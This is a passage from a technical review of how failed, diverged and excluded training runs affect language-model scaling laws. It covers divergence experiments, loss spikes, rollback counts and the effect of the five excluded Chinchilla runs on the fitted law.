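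Benchmark designers have tried other values for failed runs. *AMLB* substitutes the score of a predictor that ignores its inputs. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) describes a mixed rule. If a method fails in less than 20 percent of repetitions, the rule replaces the missing results with random draws from a normal distribution fitted to the method's other results. Above 20 percent, it uses the worst possible value. Under this rule, A's failures would receive losses near 2.50, like its successful runs, while B's would receive the worst possible value.

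Ranking the runs avoids having to assign a loss to failures, because a failed run ranks below every finished run. Suppose that the losses of both methods' finished runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, and pick one run of each method at random. B has the better result 52 percent of the time and A 44 percent, and both fail in the remaining 4 percent. If B's success rate drops to 30 percent, A wins 67 percent of the pairs and B 26 percent. These percentages are the same whether a failure counts as 6 nats or 10.4. The median has a similar advantage, because it is the loss of a finished run as long as more than half of the runs succeed.

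Ranking missing runs last is more appropriate for some runs than for others. Pawel and colleagues discuss a distinction between methods that run out of time or memory, which have a true result that nobody observed, and methods that can't complete the calculation, which may have none. A diverged run is closer to the second case. A run that an engineer stopped early might have finished well, so last place can be too low. If its partial loss curve is still available, a statistical correction may be more suitable.

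Ranks also hide the size of a difference. B would win as many pairs against a slightly worse method as against a much worse one, once the gap exceeded the scatter. Dolan and Moré's performance profiles keep some of this information. For each problem, they divide a program's running time by that of the fastest program. The profile then shows what share of the problems the program solved within any given multiple of the best time. A program that fails on a problem receives a ratio larger than any the successful programs reached, so it loses credit for that problem while its rivals keep theirs. The exact value of that ratio doesn't affect the comparison.

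The ranking of training algorithms can depend on what counts as a failure. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) used performance profiles to compare 13 algorithms on nine tasks, each with a target score and a time limit. An algorithm that missed the target received an infinite time for that task. The winner, a version of Schedule-Free AdamW, reached only six of the nine targets. A version of another algorithm, Muon, rose from sixth to first when the researchers made every target 12 percent easier, although the overall scores were more stable than the ranks. Easing every target by the same percentage also helps more on some tasks than on others. With targets 10 percent easier, a baseline algorithm needed only about 5 percent of its original time to reach the target for predicting clicks on advertisements, but about 75 percent for language modeling.

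## How often runs fail, and whether larger models fail more

Leaving out failed runs changes the slope of a scaling law if the failure rate changes with model size. The evidence on this comes from small experiments repeated many times and from the logs of a few large runs, each done once. In the main experiment, larger models failed more often when researchers trained them on bad data, but no model failed on clean data with the same settings. The logs show many problems in one very large model and no steady increase with size among the smaller ones.

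### Divergence in repeated experiments

The noisy-data study by Zhang and colleagues is the most direct test. They trained models of 472 million to 5.2 billion parameters on text from the Llama 4 training data, mixed with random tokens to provoke failures. They ran each setting with 20 seeds and used their 600-step rule to identify divergence.

In a 540-million-parameter model with 55 percent noise, random tokens drawn from a set of only five caused more divergence than tokens drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000. Whether the five tokens were common or rare in ordinary text made almost no difference. Inserting noise between the real tokens did more harm than overwriting them. To compare model sizes, Zhang and colleagues used the most harmful combination, inserted noise drawn from a set of five tokens.

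Larger models diverged more often at the same noise level, and more noise raised the divergence rate at every size. The researchers varied width (the length of the vector that represents each token) and depth (the number of layers) separately. Widening a 10-layer model from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters had little effect on the divergence rate. Deepening a model of fixed width from 5 to 35 layers had a large effect, although the parameter count rose only from 1.1 to 2.5 billion. The 35-layer model diverged in 15 percent of runs with just 5 percent noise.

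That 15 percent is three runs out of 20, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. The difference between three failures in 20 noisy runs and none in 20 clean ones would not be statistically significant (p = 0.23, two-sided Fisher's exact test). The evidence that depth matters comes from the trend across many settings.

On clean data with the same settings, none of the 20 seeds diverged at any model size. For a single size, this is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent, because at that rate all 20 runs would succeed 5 percent of the time (0.861^20 ≈ 0.05). The study lists 11 model shapes. If they all had the same failure rate, 220 runs on clean data without a failure would put it below about 1.4 percent, but whether size affects the failure rate is the point in dispute.

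Two features of the setup probably made the models more likely to diverge than current large ones. First, the learning rate peaked at 0.0185. Zhang and colleagues used μP, which normally lowers the rate for most weights as a model gets wider. In their widest model, this would reduce it to about 0.0012, still roughly eight times the peak rate for the largest model in *K2-Horizon*. Second, the models lacked QK-Norm, the normalization step that Marin added to rescue its 32-billion-parameter run. When Zhang and colleagues added a version of it to their 540-million-parameter model, no runs diverged, even with 70 percent noise, where all 20 seeds had diverged before. A failure rate measured without this step is therefore a poor guide to how often models that have it fail.

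### How a run breaks down

QK-Norm works on the attention layers, where a model decides how much each token should draw on the others. Each token has a query vector q and a key vector k, both with d numbers. The layer scores the relevance of token j to token i with the attention logit

z_ij = (q_i · k_j)/√d

and a function called softmax converts these logits into weights that add up to 1. If one logit is 1 higher than another, its token gets 2.7 times the weight. If it is 20 higher, its token gets about 485 million times the weight. As queries and keys grow longer during training, the gaps widen until a single token takes almost all the weight. A weight p responds to a change in its own logit at a rate of p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, so later updates can hardly correct the layer.

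Zhang and colleagues measured the largest attention logit at step 1,000. In runs on clean data with a higher learning rate, divergence appeared when this logit exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data, it appeared above about 1,800, and the logits never reached 4,000 even when every run diverged. QK-Norm limits the logits by rescaling queries and keys to a standard length. With 128 numbers per vector, the logit then can't exceed √128, or about 11, apart from any scaling the model learns.

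Low-precision arithmetic can also break a run. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, and the widely used BF16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again. These rounding errors do little harm if they are as often positive as negative, because they mostly cancel.

Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, studied a case in which they didn't cancel. For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2, a small language model, could fail suddenly after several thousand steps when they trained it in BF16 with flash attention, a method that computes attention with less memory. Qiu and Yao replayed the batches from a failed run in the same order and replaced one part of the calculation at a time. They traced the failure to the output of the attention calculation in the model's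 second layer. Rounding made this output slightly wrong, and training used it to calculate the next update to the query weights. The resulting error in the update was approximately

c × (Σ ε_T) × R

where c is a constant, ε_T is the error that rounding caused for token T, and R is a matrix that stayed nearly the same from one token and step to the next. In the steps before the failure, the sum of the ε_T was consistently positive, so each update pushed the weights further in the same direction. The weights grew until the loss exploded. Calculating the attention output in 32-bit precision kept training stable, and so did a small change that removed the bias in the rounding.

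The model had only 12 layers, so this kind of failure can happen in small models, but it takes time to develop. Over n steps, a constant error grows in proportion to n and random errors in proportion to √n, so after 10,000 steps the constant error has grown 10,000-fold and the random one about 100-fold. Larger models usually train on more data and for longer, so some failures that seem to come from size may come from the length of training.

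Mixture-of-experts models have a further weak point in their routing. Each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how routing can become too concentrated. If training favors the expert that already has the highest score for a token, each update widens its lead. A higher learning rate widens the lead faster, and a smaller batch makes it fluctuate more. Developers often add a balancing term to the loss to counteract this. With this term, routing in a model with 8 billion parameters usually recovered, but it stayed concentrated at the highest learning rate tested.

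Mixture-of-experts models don't seem to be more sensitive to bad data than ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues compared the two at three sizes, with the same number of parameters used per token, and found similar divergence rates. The share of noise an expert received was also unrelated to the size of its output.

### Failures that the loss doesn't show

A run can be going wrong while its loss still looks normal. Huang and colleagues showed this by deliberately damaging the attention calculation in their 8-billion-parameter model, removing digits from two of the numbers that training uses to calculate its updates. In the most severe version, the loss was still falling at step 15,000 and accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning was still improving, but the loss began to rise at around step 19,000.

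By then, the updates to the attention weights were already less evenly spread over different directions than in a healthy run. Huang and colleagues measured this spread with a quantity called stable rank, which was 51 percent of its healthy value. The stable rank of the weights themselves was still at 96 percent, because the accumulated weights hid the recent changes. In a milder version of the fault, the loss didn't start rising until about step 36,000.

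If the first of these runs had been scheduled to end at step 15,000, it would have counted as a success. Short experiments can therefore understate the failure rate of a recipe that developers later use for much longer runs. But Huang and colleagues created the fault themselves, so their results don't show how often such faults occur in practice.

Some faults might never appear in the training loss. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel relays a conversation with an unnamed person about why pretraining fails. One example is a form of routing in which each expert chooses its tokens from the whole text, so whether it accepts a token can depend on later ones. This gives the model information during training that it won't have when it generates text, and a good training loss may therefore not carry over to actual use.

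Patel also repeats claims that similar faults affected several well-known models, but he calls one of these claims a rumor and gives no documents for the others. To illustrate a real problem with the FP16 number format, the notes describe adding 1 repeatedly and getting stuck at 1,024. The total would actually get stuck at 2,048, because FP16 can represent every whole number up to that point. The unnamed person also expects new kinds of failure to keep appearing as models grow, which is an informed opinion at best.

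### The records of large runs

Developers of very large models have reported instability for years. PaLM's loss spiked roughly 20 times during training, and Huang and colleagues mention that GLM-130B's developers reported both spikes and divergence when training at the scale of 100 billion parameters. These reports show that large runs can be unstable, but testing whether they are less stable than smaller runs requires the same measurements at several sizes.

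*K2-Horizon* reports rollback counts for six models. It counts a rollback whenever a run went back more than 250 steps, which is the interval between checkpoints. The last two columns of the table adjust the counts for the length of each run, measured in training steps and in tokens. The 36B model is a mixture of experts that uses about 4.7 billion parameters per token, and the 375B model uses about 23.6 billion.

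| Model | Layers | Rollbacks | Per 100,000 steps | Per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 28 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3.7B | 36 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 7B | 36 | 43 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 32B | 64 | 13 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 36B | 48 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 375B, first phase | 61 | 29 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| 375B, second phase | 61 | 11 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

The largest model had the highest rate, during its first phase, but the rate did not rise steadily with size among the smaller models. The 7B and 32B models are especially useful to compare because they trained on identical batches at every step. The 7B model needed more than three times as many rollbacks, even though the 32B model had nearly twice as many layers. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, but in that pair the 36B model had five rollbacks and the 3.7B model had one. Each model was trained only once, so any of these differences could be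 due to chance.

The 375B model's rate fell by two thirds between its two phases, although its size, architecture and peak learning rate stayed the same. The cause isn't clear, because the K2 Team had changed the mix of training data and restarted the optimizer, and the model had already trained on 7 trillion tokens. The drop shows that a single model's rate can vary by about as much as the rates of the 7B and 32B models differ.

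The learning-rate schedule may also affect when spikes occur. In the team's earlier model, *K2-V2*, most spikes came in the first 40 percent of training, as the learning rate gradually fell. The 0.9B model in *K2-Horizon* also had a falling learning rate, and 91 percent of its spikes came in that period. The other models kept their learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining, and only 43 to 67 percent of their spikes came that early. The team suggests that the constant learning rate is the reason. If so, comparing a large model on one schedule with a small model on another would mix the effects of schedule and size.

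Rollbacks also depend on how quickly engineers step in. At step 84,114 of the first phase, the 375B model's loss began to rise, going from about 0.9 to 5.4. That branch of training ended 433 steps later with the loss still above normal, and the run resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, this would not count as a divergence, because it didn't last 600 steps. The 375B model might never have diverged by that definition, because its developers stepped in before 600 steps had passed.

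Restarts from the same checkpoint can also fail repeatedly. Of the six attempts that reached the steps around 199,540, five spiked there again. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. Counting every restart as a separate failure would exaggerate the number of independent problems.

The choice between steps and tokens also affects the comparison with small models. If Zhang and colleagues' 220 clean runs all lasted the full 20,000 steps, they covered about 1.1 trillion tokens in total. No failures in that many tokens is consistent with a rate of up to about 2.6 per trillion, which is also the 375B model's average rollback rate, so the small models may have been no more stable per token. But they were far more stable per step. The 220 runs covered 4.4 million steps, ten times as many as the large model took. No failures in that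 many steps implies a rate below about 0.07 per 100,000, compared with 8.9 rollbacks per 100,000 for the large model. The results differ because the large model processed about 130 times as many tokens per step. Neither comparison is exact, because a rollback is a milder event than a divergence.

### Spikes as a measure of failure

Loss spikes are easier to count than failed runs, but many do no lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes continued training of language models at two sizes on a mix of text and biological data. Several spikes occurred at both sizes, and the loss recovered each time without intervention. The researchers found essentially the same loss on held-out data at checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike.

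*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters, distinguishes narrow spikes from wide ones. Narrow spikes last only a few steps and have little effect, but wide ones can lower benchmark scores almost to the level of random guessing. The developers found spikes difficult to eliminate completely. When their system detects a spike, it skips the update and puts the data back into a later batch. If the spike continues, the system lowers the learning rate. A run managed this way may need few rollbacks even if it is often unstable, so it is hard to compare with the runs in *K2-Horizon*.

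A larger model's results can also be much less reliable even if its loss spikes no more often. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) trained models with 162 million and 404 million parameters at a high learning rate, with five seeds each. With the standard optimizer, their average spike scores were almost identical, at 0.088 and 0.085. But the standard error of the final loss was 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.278 for the larger one. The standard deviations across seeds were therefore about 0.03 and 0.62, so at least one run of the larger model probably went badly wrong. The larger model's average loss was also higher, at 3.92 against 3.70. With a penalty that limits the growth of the output logits, the larger model's average loss fell to 3.21 and its standard error to 0.008.

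In this experiment, the larger model was less reliable at the same learning rate, and one change to the recipe fixed the problem. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. Larger models seem to have a smaller margin for error, but whether they fail more often in practice depends on whether developers stay within it.

Whether a run fails can depend as much on the data as on the model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traced two spikes at the start of training to text with very little variety, such as a single token repeated over the model's entire context. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that noise from a small set of tokens is the most harmful. A laboratory that cleans its data more carefully for expensive runs could therefore have fewer failures in large models than in small ones.

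### Whether smooth runs get more attention

According to Huang and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2 reported training it on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. They had introduced an optimizer called MuonClip, which limits the growth of attention logits. The run was slightly longer than the 375B model's, which used 15.1 trillion tokens, so this is strong evidence that instability isn't inevitable at that scale.

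Published reports are limited evidence about how often large runs go smoothly. A developer with a new stabilizing method has a good reason to publish a smooth loss curve to show that the method works. A developer whose run failed may have no model to release and so no technical report to write. If both tendencies are common, published reports will make large runs look more stable than they are. Researchers studying the causes of instability have the opposite incentive, because they need unstable runs. Qiu and Yao chose their case because it failed, and Zhang and colleagues chose their noise because it caused divergence.

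Measuring the net effect would require a list of large runs that includes those without a public report. The available reports do show how much spike counts depend on what developers include. Leaving out the discarded branches would have hidden more than two thirds of the spikes in the first phase of the 375B model's training. A claim of zero spikes is therefore most informative when it covers discarded branches and abandoned attempts.

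### Computing power outside the final run

Researchers can also look for missing runs in records of computing time, because failed runs use computing power even if nobody reports their results. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing time used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The final runs took about 1.49 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Development took another 6.85 million, or 82.2 percent of the total. These figures exclude 4.9 million hours that the team used to generate training data on a different type of chip.

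Development took 68.5 percent of the computing time for pretraining, where the final runs are very large, and more than 91 percent for every later stage, including 97.1 percent for a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had put development's share at about 50 percent for a simpler process that was mostly pretraining. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the greater number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

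These percentages give an upper limit on the computing power that failed runs could have used, not a failure rate. They cover all development, which also includes searches for good settings and tests that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. Many of those runs finish normally and do what the researchers wanted, so the limit is too high to be of much help.

The same problem affects the company figures from Denain and Wu, who estimated that final runs accounted for 10 to 23 percent of spending on computing for research and development. They point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, partly because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Experiments may therefore account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

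The estimate for OpenAI has additional uncertainty. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's article, based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. Over three years, the total would be $6 billion, and the share for final runs would fall from 9.6 to 8 percent. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI gave a projected total of about $9 billion for OpenAI in 2025.

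*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) comes closer to measuring failed runs. The experiments behind its main results used 1,929.8 GPU-hours. Another 448.5 GPU-hours, or 19 percent of the total, went to attempts that contributed nothing to the results, mostly runs that failed, were cancelled or had their results overwritten by a later run. The models were small and unlike large language models, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere. It also can't be converted into a share of runs, because a failed run may stop after a few minutes or use as much computing time as a successful one.

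## How much excluded runs move pretraining scaling laws

A few papers describe the runs they excluded from a scaling law in enough detail to show the effect. In the clearest case, excluding five of 245 runs changed the recommended balance between model size and data. A laboratory that followed the wrong recommendation would waste about a tenth of its computing budget. Other steps in fitting a scaling law can cause similar or larger errors. Most papers report too little for anyone to check.

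### Filtering runs by their final loss

Zhang, Wen and Ma collected training logs from two public projects, Marin and StepLaw, and fine-tuned a language model to predict a run's final loss from its full list of settings. Before fine-tuning, they removed unfinished runs, runs with a final loss above 4 nats, and runs that ended more than 0.3 nats above the best run with the same model size and amount of data. They also removed runs they considered unstable because the loss rose with an average slope of more than 0.001 over any 5 percent of training. This left 2,549 runs from Marin and 2,581 from StepLaw. They don't report how many runs the filter removed, but both projects' logs are public, so other researchers could count them.

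The 0.3-nat rule selects runs by the same quantity the study tries to predict. If two runs with identical settings end 0.2 and 0.4 nats above the best run, only the first stays in the data, so the predictor overestimates how well those settings work on average. Controlling for the settings can't correct this, because the two runs differ only in their outcomes.

The rule excluding runs more than 0.3 nats above the best loss at their size has little effect on a law fitted to the frontier, because it never excludes the best run. The 4-nat limit adds little, because the 0.3-nat rule is stricter wherever the best loss is below 3.7. The frontier could still move if the best run at some size was excluded as unfinished or unstable. If the slope in the stability rule is per training step, that rule is also much stricter for short runs. A 10,000-step run would fail if its loss rose by 0.5 nats within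 500 steps, while a 100,000-step run would fail only if its loss rose by 5 nats within 5,000 steps.

A law fitted to average results can change much more. In the earlier illustrative example, the reducible loss fell from 1.0 to 0.7 nats over a thousandfold increase in scale. Suppose those are the losses of the best runs, and that the small-model runs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 nats above the best one and the large-model runs from 0 to 0.3. The filter removes the worst half of the small runs and none of the large ones. The small runs' average falls from 1.30 to 1.15, while the large runs' average stays at 0.85. The fitted exponent drops from 0.062 to 0.044, so it goes from above the best runs' exponent of 0.052 to below it.

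Filtering also makes the predictor look more accurate. Its average error was 0.0097 nats on StepLaw runs with model sizes similar to those in its training data. Zhang, Wen and Ma had filtered the logs before setting aside the test runs, so the test contained no failures of the kinds they had removed. If one test run in 100 had diverged and its prediction had been off by 3 nats, the average error would have been about 0.04 nats.

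When the researchers used the predictor to choose settings for larger models, it tended to suggest learning rates that were too high. They think this is because its training data came from small models, which use higher learning rates. The filter may also have contributed, since it removed the runs that diverged, and a high learning rate is a common cause of divergence. Training a second version on the unfiltered logs would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

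### Five high-loss runs in the Chinchilla data

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods for Chinchilla, one of which was to fit the formula for L(N,D) directly to the final losses of their runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate this fit by reconstructing the data from a published figure. Each dot's position gave the model size and training compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats.

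Hoffmann and colleagues reported training over 400 models, but only 245 could be recovered from their figure. It isn't clear why the other 155 or more are missing. According to Li and colleagues, the original paper describes the figure as including every model trained for the paper. Besiroglu and colleagues treat the recovered runs as a random sample of the full set in their statistical tests, which would be wrong if the missing runs had unusual losses.

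The replication deliberately left out five of the 245 runs. These five had the fewest training tokens per parameter, less than 0.4, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. They belonged to a group of runs that used about 10^19 FLOPs. Some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models trained with similar computing power, and Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain the higher losses.

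They checked whether the exclusion affected their main conclusion, that the published Chinchilla law fits the data poorly. The table gives each law's log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed losses are if the law is correct. Higher values mean a better fit, but only values in the same column are comparable.

| Law | Without the five runs | With the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 562 | 532 |
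| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 838 | 714 |
| Best fit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 880 | 758 |

The new fit beats the unrounded original by 42 without the five runs and by 43 with them, so the conclusion holds either way. The five runs match the formula badly. They lowered the bottom row of the table by 122, whereas five runs with an average fit would have raised it by about 18.

Besiroglu and colleagues also refitted the law with the five runs restored, and its coefficients changed considerably. For a fixed budget C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α + β)). The last two rows below are calculated from the paper's coefficients, using Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

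| | Without the five runs | With the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.82 | 1.89 |
| α | 0.348 | 0.345 |
| β | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| Standard error of β | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| β/(α + β) | 0.513 | 0.567 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | 18 | 6 |

The paper lists 0.512 for β/(α + β) and a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter for the fit with all 245 runs. The 0.512 doesn't match the α and β printed beside it, and the 25.6 doesn't match the coefficients at this budget.

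Training on 6 tokens per parameter would waste about 10 percent of the computing power, compared with reaching the same loss at the best ratio, if the law without the five runs is correct. Training on 18 would waste about as much if the law with them is correct. The data aren't precise enough to show which law is right, since restoring the runs moves β/(α + β) by 1.7 times its standard error in the larger fit. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the runs and still found that their fit was consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOPs.

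A programming choice had a larger effect than the five runs. Hoffmann and colleagues' code averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. The resulting law put the best ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter. According to the law fitted without the five runs, training at that ratio would waste about 15 percent of Chinchilla's training compute. Chinchilla's developers avoided this by relying on their other two methods, which gave a ratio of about 20.

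### How the Huber loss limits the effect of outliers

Both teams fitted their laws with the Huber loss, which measures the error of a fitted curve and is separate from the training loss of the models. Let r be the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss. The Huber loss is

H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ

with δ = 0.001 in the Chinchilla fits. The slope of H determines how hard a run pulls on the curve. It equals r for small misses and stays at δ or −δ for larger ones.

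A run with a loss 70 percent above the prediction has |r| = ln 1.7, or 0.53, but it pulls the fit no harder than a run that missed by 0.1 percent. Most runs in the reconstructed data probably miss by more than 0.1 percent, because reading a loss from a color can by itself cause an error of about 0.4 percent. If so, nearly every run pulls equally hard, either up or down, and the fit behaves much like a median.

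Five runs out of 245 could still change β because the Huber loss limits the influence of a large residual, but not how strongly a run's predicted loss responds to β. For a model trained with 10^19 FLOPs, the data term B/D^β makes up about 37 percent of the predicted loss at 0.3 tokens per parameter and about 19 percent at 20 tokens per parameter. The five runs also had unusually high losses, so they all shift the estimate of β in the same direction.

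Replacing squared errors with the Huber loss changes the fit only modestly. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs both ways. The Huber loss lowered β from 0.459 to 0.408, but lowered β/(α + β) only from 0.567 to 0.557.

A few diverged runs would not dominate a Huber fit if many other runs had similar model sizes and amounts of data. They would matter more at the largest model size, where there may be no other runs to balance them.

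Fits that minimize squared error are sensitive to outliers. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) used this method to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 published models. They found that including one badly behaved model could cause large errors in predicting the largest model in a family, although adding more models reduced the harm. This supports leaving out bad runs when the aim is to predict a normal one. However, they found unusual models hard to identify, even with cross-validation, which predicts each part of the data from the rest.

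### Putting poorly tuned runs back

Li and colleagues came close to testing what happens when bad runs are put back into a scaling-law fit. They trained models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters at several learning rates, then fitted one law to the best run at each combination of model size and amount of data, and another to all the runs. They were surprised to find that the two laws were very similar. When they used a single learning rate for every model, the results varied widely with the rate they chose.

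One possible explanation is that a sweep includes poor learning rates at every model size. If these raise the loss by a similar proportion at each size, the curve moves up without changing its slope. A single fixed rate changes the slope because it suits some sizes better than others. In these experiments, the best rate for the 12-million-parameter models was four times that for the 1-billion-parameter models.

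The result suggests that including mediocre runs can be harmless, but it doesn't show the effect of including failed ones. Li and colleagues don't report separately on runs that diverged, and neither Besiroglu and colleagues nor Zhang, Wen and Ma refit a law after restoring diverged or unfinished runs.

### Leaving out runs by their settings

Choosing runs by their settings instead of their results avoids the bias from selecting on the outcome, but it can still change a scaling law by removing the data needed to estimate it. Li and colleagues fitted one law to models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter and another to models trained on at least 22. Above 10^22 FLOPs, the best ratio under each law fell within the range its own data covered, below 18 for the first and above 22 for the second.

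Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain why coverage matters. If every run uses k tokens per parameter, then D = kN and the formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

When α and β are nearly equal, the last two terms shrink together as the model grows, so the data determine little more than the sum A + B/k^β. Many pairs of A and B fit equally well but give different predictions for models trained at other ratios.

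To test this, the researchers trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other combined 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes. Laws fitted to the second design predicted the test runs better in 97.3 percent of comparisons. For models trained on Wikipedia, the best use of ten times as much computing power would be a model 2.3 times as large under the first design's law and 4.8 times as large under the second's.

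The advantage is less certain for larger models. Kricheli and colleagues also compared subsets of runs from five public collections, and the design with broader coverage did better only 47 percent of the time under their standard criterion.

When they repeated their own Wikipedia experiment in the BF16 number format, the test set was missing 14 of the 42 fixed-ratio runs. The two designs were almost level on those 42 runs in the standard version, so losing some of them could have favored the design with broader coverage. The effect was probably small, because that design won 99.7 percent of the Wikipedia comparisons with the full test set and 98.7 percent with the incomplete one.

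Kricheli and colleagues measure coverage by how much k^(−β) varies between runs, which gives low ratios the most weight. With β = 0.28, k^(−β) is 2.5 at the lowest ratio in the Chinchilla data (0.036), 0.43 at 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.20 at the highest ratio (341). The five Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped are therefore among the most informative for separating A from B, provided the formula holds at such low ratios. If it doesn't, including them distorts the fitted law at all other ratios.

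Leaving out the start of training is easier to justify. Choshen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to checkpoints from throughout each run and found that early losses were sometimes misleading. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, dropping the first 10 billion tokens cut the prediction error from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent.

### When exclusions correct a biased method

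Czech and colleagues studied another Chinchilla method, which many laboratories use. For each of several computing budgets, researchers train models of different sizes and fit a parabola to the loss against log N. The lowest point of the parabola gives the best size for that budget, and a line through these points on logarithmic scales predicts the best size for larger budgets.

The method fits a parabola to a curve with a different shape, so it can be wrong even without random noise. If α and β differ, the true curve is steeper on one side, and the lowest point of the fitted parabola moves away from the true optimum. With Chinchilla's published exponents, the intercept of the final line was off by 4.1 percent when model sizes ranged from one sixteenth to 16 times the best size, and by 0.3 percent when they ranged from half to twice the best size. Centering the range on the wrong size adds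 another error, which can also change the slope of the line.

Czech and colleagues applied the method to data they read from a figure in Meta's Llama 3 paper. For a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the method gave a token count about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of L(N,D) did. They estimate that training on that many tokens would waste 6.5 percent of the budget, or $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million.

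They then removed runs far from the center of each parabola, individual outliers, and all runs at compute budgets where the curve was too flat to locate a minimum. The parabola method then nearly agreed with the direct fit to the unfiltered Llama 3 data. On the Chinchilla data, the estimated waste fell from 37.9 to 12.5 percent. Some of these filters select runs by their losses, but they improved the estimate because a parabola approximates the curve well only near the minimum.

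Expressing the errors as wasted computing power makes them easier to compare.

| Source of error | Budget in FLOPs | Share of budget wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly keeping or dropping the five Chinchilla runs | 5.9 × 10^23 | About 10% |
| Stopping the Chinchilla fit too early | 5.9 × 10^23 | About 15% |
| Parabola method on Chinchilla data, unfiltered | 5.8 × 10^23 | 37.9% |
| Parabola method on Chinchilla data, filtered | 5.8 × 10^23 | 12.5% |
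| Parabola method on Llama 3 data, unfiltered | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6.5% |

Each percentage depends on a particular fitted law being correct, so small differences between the rows mean little. The percentages all concern how to divide a budget between model size and data. Errors in predicting the loss itself can be much larger.

### Different laws that fit the same runs

More than one scaling law may fit the same runs, even when the formula is the same. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) showed this in *Ambiguous Fits* with four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 data. They fitted each set with the usual method, which searches from many starting combinations of parameters and keeps the best result. Then they looked for other laws that fitted the runs at least as well, and compared the laws' predictions at up to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data.

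For one set of runs, the most pessimistic law required 14 times as much computing power as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss. For another set, it required up to 146 times as much. These are minimum estimates, because a more thorough search could find laws that were further apart.

Part of the gap arose because the usual method hadn't found the best fit, leaving errors 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. To separate this failure from real ambiguity, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that divides the possible parameter values into boxes and calculates a lower limit on the fitting error in each. It discards boxes that can't contain a good enough fit and keeps dividing the rest. On artificial data, they found two laws within 1 percent of the minimum error whose implied computing requirements differed 75-fold. They didn't have enough computing power to do the same for the four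 real datasets.

The most extreme laws that fit set the ends of the 14-fold range, and missing runs shift the whole range. A laboratory that calculated it from the surviving runs alone would therefore have it in the wrong place. The shift can be small compared with the width of the range. In the earlier example where larger models lost more runs, the curve understated the required scale by a factor of about 2.3, which would be hard to detect within a 14-fold range.

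### What papers leave unreported

Few papers provide enough information to repeat these checks. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 gave a fitted law, but only 28 described how they fitted it. Nineteen shared their analysis code, and 17 provided their models' scores or checkpoints. To test the effect of an exclusion in the other 34, a reader would have to get the data from the authors or reconstruct it from a figure, as Besiroglu and colleagues did.

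Some of the papers report what they left out. According to the survey, one study dropped its smallest models, and Hoffmann and colleagues left out early checkpoints. Muennighoff and colleagues removed runs that performed badly because they had too many parameters or had passed over the data too many times. The first two exclusions depend on model size or how far training had got, but the third also depends on how well the run performed.

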